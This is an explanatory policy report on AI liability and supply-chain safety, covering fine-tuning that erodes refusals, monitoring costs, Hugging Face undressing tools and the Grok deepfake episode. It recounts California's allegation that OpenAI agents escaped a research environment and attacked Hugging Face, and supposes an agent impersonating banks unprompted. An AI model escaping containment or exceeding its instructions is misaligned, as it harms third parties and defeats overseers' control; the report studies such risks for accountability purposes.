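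Two older cases show how differently courts can treat liability for crimes committed by someone else. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder assaulted a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and controlled its common areas. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gun makers liable to shooting victims for careless marketing and distribution. It found the connection between the makers, the criminals and the victims too remote.

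A company that publishes a model's weights looks more like the gun maker, because it has no relationship with the victim and no control over downloaded copies. A company that runs the model on its own servers is closer to the landlord, especially if it has received reports of earlier fraud. The two fine-tuners could say they never expected their sales model to help criminals, but a firm that advertises a model as free of refusals would find that much harder to argue.

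The pensioner's negligence claim could also fail because she suffered no physical injury or property damage, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in such claims. She has a much stronger claim against the gang, but she cannot find them.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims do not have to prove that a company was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect, which helps victims who cannot inspect the model. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

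The Directive also weakens the defence that someone else's crime caused the damage. If a defective product and a third party's act together caused it, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The main question is therefore whether the model was defective. Courts will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes, its ability to keep learning after release. It remains uncertain whether a model is defective because a determined criminal can get past its safeguards.

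A fine-tuner who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, can also become liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use one test for both laws, so that whoever becomes a new model provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would be simpler for companies, but courts need not adopt it, so a fine-tuner using one fifty-thousandth of the compute threshold could still count as a manufacturer.

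The pensioner would still get nothing under the Directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not stolen savings. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which may protect hobbyists who fine-tune models. A schoolgirl diagnosed with an illness after classmates made fake nudes of her might have a better case, at least against a company that sold the app they used.

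### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent court case about a developer's safeguards concerns an attack that nobody set out to make, rather than misuse. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the hosting platform. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

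California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco on 16 November. The Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

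The state sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence. The unfair competition claim rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances about safety, while public nuisance law deals with dangers to the community at large. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to fix the danger. Even if the state wins, Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. Because the case concerns a developer testing its own models, a ruling would have little direct bearing on fine-tuners or deployers.

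### When an agent commits the breach

In the fraud case, the companies can blame a gang that chose to commit a crime. When an agent breaks into a network on its own initiative, there may be no criminal to blame, and a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who intended the break-in. A victim cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, and its actions are hard to describe as a third party's independent choice. The company that ran the agent therefore loses its most natural defence, and the dispute is about what the company should have foreseen and prevented.

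Lawyers disagree about how hard that is to show. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that an agent's user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, often unpredictably, so responsibility based on foresight and control may become increasingly unworkable. Blycha and colleagues answer that the law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it would happen. Once developers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

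Blycha and colleagues have the better argument when companies have already seen similar incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer that tests hacking agents with weak containment would struggle to argue that another escape was unimaginable. Their argument is weaker for a new kind of harm, or for a small deployer that nobody has warned.

Suppose a shop uses the two fine-tuners' model as an agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent starts impersonating customers' banks without being told to. The shop probably could not blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the shop might try to recover its losses from the fine-tuners, and they might blame the large company.

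Settling that dispute would require finding out where the behaviour came from. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same test on both versions. If the original behaves properly under the same instructions, the fault more likely lies with the fine-tuning. If both impersonate the bank, there is more reason to suspect the large company. The test works only if the fine-tuners recorded which version they started from and the shop kept the agent's instructions and logs.

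## What fine-tuners and model hosting platforms must check

Running the same test on the original and modified models can settle a dispute after something has gone wrong, but it is more useful before release, when the fine-tuner can still fix the model. Few fine-tuners have a legal duty to run it, because few come near the compute thresholds in EU or American state law. Voluntary guidance and companies that sell fine-tuning as a service set most of the expectations for fine-tuners. Hosting platforms mostly follow their own rules.

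### The fine-tuner's procedure

The U.S. AI Safety Institute did not turn its brief advice to fine-tuners into a procedure. More detail comes from Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report on a 2024 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub. Together the two documents suggest roughly these steps:

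1. *Read the initial developer's risk information.* Look for uses the developer advises against, the results of its refusal tests, and any steps it recommends to people who build on the model.
2. *Screen the training data.* Remove examples that teach a harmful task, and check images against databases of known child abuse material. In the fraud case, the two fine-tuners could have looked for sales calls in which the seller lied about who was phoning.
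3. *Test before and after.* Put the same harmful requests to the original and the tuned model and count how many each one answers. Test any dangerous capability that the new data might improve, such as finding software vulnerabilities after training on code.
4. *Restore or add safeguards.* Train the refusals back in, or put a misuse classifier around the model, then repeat the tests. A classifier protects only the copies that the fine-tuner runs.
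5. *Decide whether to release.* If the remaining risk is too high, change or delay the release. The institute also suggested a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model is out.
6. *Document the change.* Record the exact version of the original, the new data, both sets of test results and the known weaknesses. Otherwise the next company may assume that the original developer's test results still apply.
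7. *Keep a channel for reports.* Publish an address, decide who answers it, and tell the initial developer about any flaw that the original model shares.

The tests in step 3 are necessary even if the data pass the screening in step 2, because harmless data can weaken refusals too.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average than before, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

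In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much broader test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They tuned eight chat models on up to five harmless datasets each, with three runs per combination, and gave each of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. In 84 of the models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues count as weakened refusal.

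The table covers the 120 models fine-tuned with a lightweight method, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Original model | Answered before tuning | Tuned models with weakened refusal | Answered by those models | Answered by the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
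| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% | 1.7–15% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% | 0.7–11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |

For the other 18, they retrained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Refusals weakened in all 18, and the tuned models answered between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests.

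General instructions and coding exercises reduced safety the most, while maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect. But the share of harmful requests that OLMo-2-13B answered rose by 23 to 35 percentage points after training on maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after tuning on the same collection of maths problems, which had barely affected that model in the tests by Cao and colleagues. A fine-tuner can't safely rely on someone else's result, even for the same model and data.

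Cao and colleagues also used a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and found that it could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 models. So the tuned models still represented the difference, although many of them refused far less often. This suggests that a repair should target refusals and doesn't need to reteach the model what is harmful.

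Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four fairly small models on harmless data and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common. On the four tasks with checkable answers, the two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, the 4-billion-parameter model ended safer, and only the smallest ended less safe.

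Results for medical models also conflict. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no significant difference overall. The medical model had the lower violation rate in exactly half the pairs. But in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical tuning cut the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

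The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Cao and colleagues counted answers that complied with the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that an automated judge flagged as harmful. A model can comply and still write something useless. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge wrongly marked many of these answers as unsafe. The evidence is strong enough to say that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, though not always.

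### Reading the results of a test

Suppose the two fine-tuners in the fraud case had tested their sales model on 200 harmful requests. The original model answers 4 of them and the tuned model answers 50:

- before tuning: 4/200 = 2%
- after tuning: 50/200 = 25%

Another 200 requests of the same kind would give slightly different rates. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The interval is 0.8% to 5.0% for the original model and 19.5% to 31.4% for the tuned one. The increase is 23 percentage points, give or take about 6, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. A claim that the rate rose twelvefold would be less reliable, because it depends on only four answers from the original model.

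Now suppose they repair the model and it answers none of the 200. They might want to report a rate of 0%, but a model with a low failure rate can easily get through 200 requests without failing. If the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is found by setting this equal to 0.05:

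- (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

At a failure rate of 1.5%, a model would answer about 150 of 10,000 harmful requests. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, fine-tuners would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

These calculations apply only to requests like the ones in the test. A set of questions about bombs is a poor test of a model that writes persuasive letters, so the two fine-tuners would need to include requests for help with fraud. They would also need to phrase some requests in unusual ways. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rephrases them.

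The interval also describes only one tuned model. Training involves random choices, so a second run on the same data produces a different model. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly several times and gave each version 440 unsafe instructions; one version carried out 73% of them and another 82%. The fine-tuner therefore has to test the exact version it plans to release, and test again whenever it retrains.

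Testing early can also save money. Cao and colleagues found that in the runs that ended with weakened refusals, about two fifths of the typical increase in harmful answers had happened by an eighth of the way through training.

### Whether a small firm can do this

Two people with a sales product may reasonably object that they are not safety researchers. They may also know too little about the original model, as Williams and colleagues noted. Srikumar and colleagues add that safety measures for a particular use can take a lot of resources, especially for smaller organisations.

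The objection is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model really helps someone make a nerve agent, the firm would need chemists, a safe way to run the test and perhaps information that governments keep secret. The objection is much less convincing for tests of refusals. The test sets and several automated judges are public. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning on a single rented graphics processor. At a minute per answer, one of the two fine-tuners could read all 400 answers from the before-and-after test in less than seven hours.

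A fine-tuner also has the tuned model, which the initial developer lacks. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a free-to-use software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, calls the downstream developer "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general rule that an organisation should take on a risk task if it has enough information and capability to act constructively, could develop that capability, or has much more of either than others in the chain.

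By that rule, fine-tuners should test refusals and initial developers should test whether the model can help with nerve agents. The 2024 workshop made initial developers mainly responsible for misuse testing and gave fine-tuners a secondary role. That still seems right for dangerous capabilities, but the 2026 results suggest that fine-tuners should be mainly responsible for testing refusals.

### Tuning through an API

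A small firm can also have the initial developer do much of the checking. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads the data, and the developer trains the model on its own servers without releasing the weights.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks that its cloud service uses for models of the GPT-4o generation. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too common. Customers can't change the limits. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories, blocks any model that fails too often in one of them, and tells the customer which categories it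 failed. OpenAI still advises customers to run their own tests.

A scan of the training data may miss an attempt to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, note that such attacks can use data that are only implicitly harmful. They built an AI agent that examines the data together with the model before and after tuning, and showed that it can catch harmful jobs before deployment. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI policy and research institute, had warned that closed models with fine-tuning APIs are much closer in risk to open models than the policy debate assumed. Checking fine-tuning jobs reduces this risk, and the company hosting a tuned model can still withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

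This option is becoming scarcer at OpenAI, which closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. Some of them may move to models they can download, where nobody will check their data or block the result.

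### Testing before the weights are public

The initial developer of an open-weight model cannot screen anyone's data or stop anyone's training run after release, so it has to do its checks beforehand. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove and offering the model through an API for a while before publishing the weights. It also advised developers to fine-tune the model when they measure its capabilities, since an attacker could do the same. Srikumar and colleagues suggest tuning a model to bring out its worst behaviour before release. They also report advice to hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because developers can do so little after release.

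OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and reported that even these did not reach the "High" capability level in its own safety framework. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method and recommended improvements to the training and the tests, many of which OpenAI said it adopted.

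A worst-case test is right for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish, because it assumes that the refusals are already gone. It is less helpful to the two people with the sales transcripts. To help them, the developer would have to measure how well the refusals survive ordinary tuning, with a study like the one by Cao and colleagues. Worst-case results can also go out of date as attackers get better data and methods, while the published weights stay available.

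### What hosting platforms should do

Most fine-tuners who work with downloaded weights share the result through a hosting platform, which gives the platform a chance to catch problems the fine-tuners missed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave platforms only brief advice on terms of service, monitoring and reporting.

Srikumar and colleagues describe how this could work. The platform gives people a structured form for reporting a model, reviews the complaint against its policies and the law, and acts on it. It can also check whether the uploader has documented the training data, the tests and the known limits. It could do this before some models go online, though pre-upload review is poorly suited to software that changes every few days. Such review might also make the platform a publisher, with more responsibility for what it hosts.

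Platforms have more control over tools that people run on the site itself. Hugging Face, for example, offers "Spaces", small applications that anyone can use in a browser. Srikumar and colleagues point out that such a platform may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can.

### How well they do it

Hugging Face has fairly strict written rules, which prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, examines how far the platform's tools meet these rules.

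They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these filtered their outputs, and none filtered the requests or photographs users submitted. They then asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so without jailbreaking.

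AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the platform for a week to see what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message without making an image. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7%, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

The 73% figure probably can't be applied to all image-editing Spaces. AI Forensics recorded no account details, so a few persistent users could have made many of the requests. It also could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. The code review may have missed filters that run elsewhere. Even so, the number of requests involving children is alarming for Spaces that did not advertise sexual content.

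France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had identified and how many it had removed. A regular transparency report, which the institute's guideline recommends, could have included both numbers.

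According to press reports cited in the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' adoption of safeguards, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true of 1.5 million Spaces written by different people in different ways. But AI Forensics checked hundreds of popular Spaces by having a language model read their code. Hugging Face could do the same and require developers of popular image editors to add a filter, without reading users' requests. The EU's new ban gives those developers a reason to comply because, as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images.

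Removal has also been inconsistent. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the platform had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July, it had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. A platform can find these models by their labels, but deciding whether they break its rules is harder because security researchers also use models that don't refuse requests.

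People can also re-upload models after a platform removes them. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face models of real people that were no longer available on Civitai, a platform for image models. Many of these models make sexual images of people without their consent. Platforms could share digital fingerprints of the files they remove so that other platforms can block exact copies. Uploaders could evade this by slightly changing the file, which gives it a new fingerprint.

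## What application developers, deployers and distribution platforms must do

A company that builds a model into a product can usually see what people ask for, and it decides who may use the product, unlike a platform that offers models for download. An app store sees much less, but it can keep the product off people's phones.

### The deployer's procedure

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its objectives for initial developers. Adapted to the photo-editing firm described earlier, they suggest seven steps:

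1. *Judge how this use and audience change the risk.* Ask how many people the product will reach and how much access each will have. A tool that lets 200 estate agents brighten pictures of kitchens is a poor way to make fake nudes. A free app for editing holiday photos is a much better one. The firm should ask again whenever it adds a feature.
2. *Pass on the initial developer's restrictions.* Put them in the app's own terms, in words that users will understand, and add any that this use needs.
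3. *Limit access.* Require an account, cap the number of requests, and keep the riskiest features for customers who pose less risk. Start with a small audience and widen it gradually.
4. *Add safeguards in the application.* Check the request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture. Test the whole application as well as the model inside it, and repeat the refusal tests if anyone has fine-tuned that model.
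5. *Monitor.* Look for misuse that gets past the safeguards, and test from time to time whether the monitoring works.
6. *Respond.* Decide in advance who may suspend an account, switch off a feature or go back to an earlier version of the model. Rehearse for cases where hours matter.
7. *Report.* Tell the initial developer about flaws in the model and share verified incidents with others who can act on them. Let people without an account report too, because the person in a fake nude is often not a user of the app.

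Most of this is easier when an application has a narrow use. The estate agents' tool can reject any photo with a person in it, which leaves little to monitor, but the holiday app would not be useful if it did the same.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a fairly harmless example of how much an agent's performance depends on who uses it. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and after some improvements the agent did substantially better in the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Testing among friendly colleagues did little to show how the agent would cope with people who enjoyed tricking it.

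### Use policies as contracts

The restrictions in step 2 usually come from an acceptable use policy, a legally binding list of things that people may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the April 2024 policies of 30 developers. Some developers publish the policy as a separate document, while others include it in their terms of service or in the licence for a downloadable model. If a user breaks the policy, the developer can restrict the user's queries or close the account. The developer has no such contractual right over uses that it only lists as out of scope in a model card, the information sheet published with a model.

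Klyman found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the policy of Writer, a smaller start-up, had 14.

| Subject | Policies that explicitly restrict it (of 30) |
| --- | --- |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Child abuse material and other harm to children | 21 |
| Privacy | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
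| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Klyman counted only explicit mentions, so the 23 developers that didn't mention weapons may still prohibit building them through a general ban on illegal activity. But the differences between policies are a nuisance for a firm that builds on several models. If it switches models, its own terms may permit something that the new developer forbids.

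The initial developer normally has a contract with the firm, and the firm has one with its users. If the firm leaves a ban out of its terms, a user who ignores that ban has not broken a promise to the firm, though they may have broken a law. Cloud companies and other distributors often have custom contracts with developers, and Klyman could not establish how far those contracts alter the published policies.

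Even a ban written into every contract may achieve nothing if each company relies on the other to enforce it. Suppose the initial developer forbids fake nudes and a photo-editing firm that uses its model copies the ban into its own terms. The developer sees 50,000 requests a day from the firm and assumes that the firm screens its users. The firm assumes that the model will refuse. Neither will hear of a breach until a victim complains. If the firm runs downloaded weights, the developer cannot see the requests.

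It is hard to know how common this is, because developers rarely publish how they enforce their policies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires model providers to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on the model, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules do require action, such as warnings or suspensions, against illegal use. But strict enforcement can shut out safety researchers and block beneficial uses.

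### A monitoring example

Monitoring is difficult mainly because misuse is rare. Suppose a chat application handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 10 of them are misuse. A classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations:

- true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, yet fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. For half the alerts to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 111,000.

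The firm could let the classifier act alone. If it only blocks individual answers, its false alerts annoy about 1,000 people a day, which may be tolerable. But if it closes accounts or reports people to the police, it seriously harms far more innocent people than guilty ones, so those decisions need a second check.

If a person spends five minutes on each alert, 1,009 alerts a day take 84 hours to review, which requires 14 reviewers reading for six hours each, weekends included. Adding a second classifier between the first one and the reviewers costs less. It can be a larger, slower model that considers the whole conversation, because it reads only about a thousandth of the traffic. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. With reviewers paid $25 an hour, the two arrangements compare as follows.

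| | Misuse that reaches a reviewer each day | Innocent conversations that reviewers read each day | Reading time per day | Labour cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People read every alert | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours | About $770,000 |
| A second classifier reads first | About 8 | 50 | 5 hours | About $44,000 |

The second classifier saves most of the money but misses roughly one more case of misuse a day. That trade is worth making for spam but probably not for conversations about nerve agents, so the firm could send every alert of that kind straight to a person. The saving may also be smaller in practice. The innocent conversations that the first classifier wrongly flags tend to be hard to classify, such as a novelist plotting a fictional murder, and the second classifier may wrongly flag them too.

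Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. Without the second classifier, staff read about 365,000 innocent conversations a year. Many will concern sensitive matters, because people who discuss abuse or illness use some of the same words as people who intend harm. The second classifier cuts this to about 18,000. The firm can reduce the intrusion further by hiding names and showing only the flagged passage at first, though a reviewer will sometimes need the rest to understand it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended this kind of tiered detection partly to protect privacy.

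None of this helps with the tenth case, which produces no alert. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day, they would find a missed case about once in three years. A better check is to plant test conversations, as the institute suggested when it advised developers to red-team their detection systems. If the classifier catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases like those is probably between 79% and 96%, though real offenders may be more inventive than the testers.

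### Grok on X

Around New Year 2026, people often used the chatbot Grok to digitally undress women and children in images on the social network X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and also owned X. xAI was therefore the initial developer, while X deployed Grok's public account and was the platform where the images spread. xAI also offered Grok through a separate app and website, and Apple and Google distributed both companies' apps.

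Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a new feature let users alter pictures on X. People replied to strangers' photos and asked Grok to undress the people in them, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's account had posted about 312,000 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

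Other tools could already make such pictures. X added a huge audience, an easy way to request them and instant publication, all of which a deployer should consider in step 1. In many supply chains the deployer can plausibly say that it knew little about the model, but here one company owned both the model and the platform.

X officially banned using Grok to make illegal content. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* said that X would treat people who prompted Grok to make such content as if they had uploaded it. This blamed users while X's own account kept publishing the deepfakes.

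### Who measured the harm

Outsiders produced the best-known figures. Conger and colleagues obtained the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether the images were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

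The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children. Since the sample came from about 4.6 million posts, this suggests some 23,000 such images of children:

- 101/20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

By chance alone, that estimate could have fallen anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The CCDH's overall share is higher than the newspaper's partly because it included men and children. The CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear as sexual and did not assess whether the people pictured had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of its estimated three million images were therefore jokes that people made about themselves, like Musk's.

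A third study, by AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. The German broadcaster DW reports that about 2% appeared to be minors. The three groups reported different shares because they counted different things over different periods, but all found sexualised images on a scale that X could hardly have missed.

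X could also have monitored for sexualised images with few false alerts. If 41% of a million images are sexualised, the classifier from the earlier example gives 369,000 true alerts and 590 false ones. Consent is still hard to judge from a picture, but X could have avoided the question by refusing to put any real person into revealing clothing, which is roughly the rule it adopted two weeks later. X had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images.

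### What X and the regulators did

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January X restricted image creation to users who paid for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it only limited who could make them. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, partly to examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as UK law requires.

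On 14 January, California's attorney general also announced an investigation. The same day, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI also blocked such images where they were illegal, but did not name those places. The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia had by then temporarily banned Grok.

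Conger and colleagues found that after the new limits, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

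The private images exposed a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom could investigate X for letting the images spread, but not xAI for making illegal images through the standalone Grok service. At most, it could consider whether xAI kept children away from pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, had wider scope and opened an investigation the same day into how both companies had developed and deployed Grok. The European Commission had started its own investigation on 26 January. On 6 February, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime in the UK. The offence applies to users and does not require the company to do anything.

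Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By 14 October, when it updated its public case file, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had not fined X or made a finding about the deepfakes. Earlier in the investigation, Ofcom found that people using accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned platforms in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

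X's two main restrictions came within 15 days of Musk's post, long before any regulator reached a decision. Publicity, the threat of fines and the national bans all came at once, so nobody can say which persuaded the company. The restrictions did not end the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's own platform in June. Reuters found Grok still making sexualised pictures even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

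### What the app stores did

An app store that requires developers to submit each new version for approval can refuse an update until the developer fixes a problem. The U.S. AI Safety Institute did not spell out this power in its brief advice to app stores. A reviewer can try a forbidden request in a few minutes, without access to the model or its training data.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple removed neither app. In a letter to senators obtained by NBC News and quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple said it had reviewed new versions of both apps in January and found that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned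 that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

Apple's threat was probably the most direct pressure anyone put on the standalone app, which Ofcom had little power over. But Apple made the threat in private, and the public learned of it only in April. Outsiders didn't know what Apple tested or what xAI changed, so they could not judge whether the final version was good enough. Later reports about Grok suggest that it may not have been.

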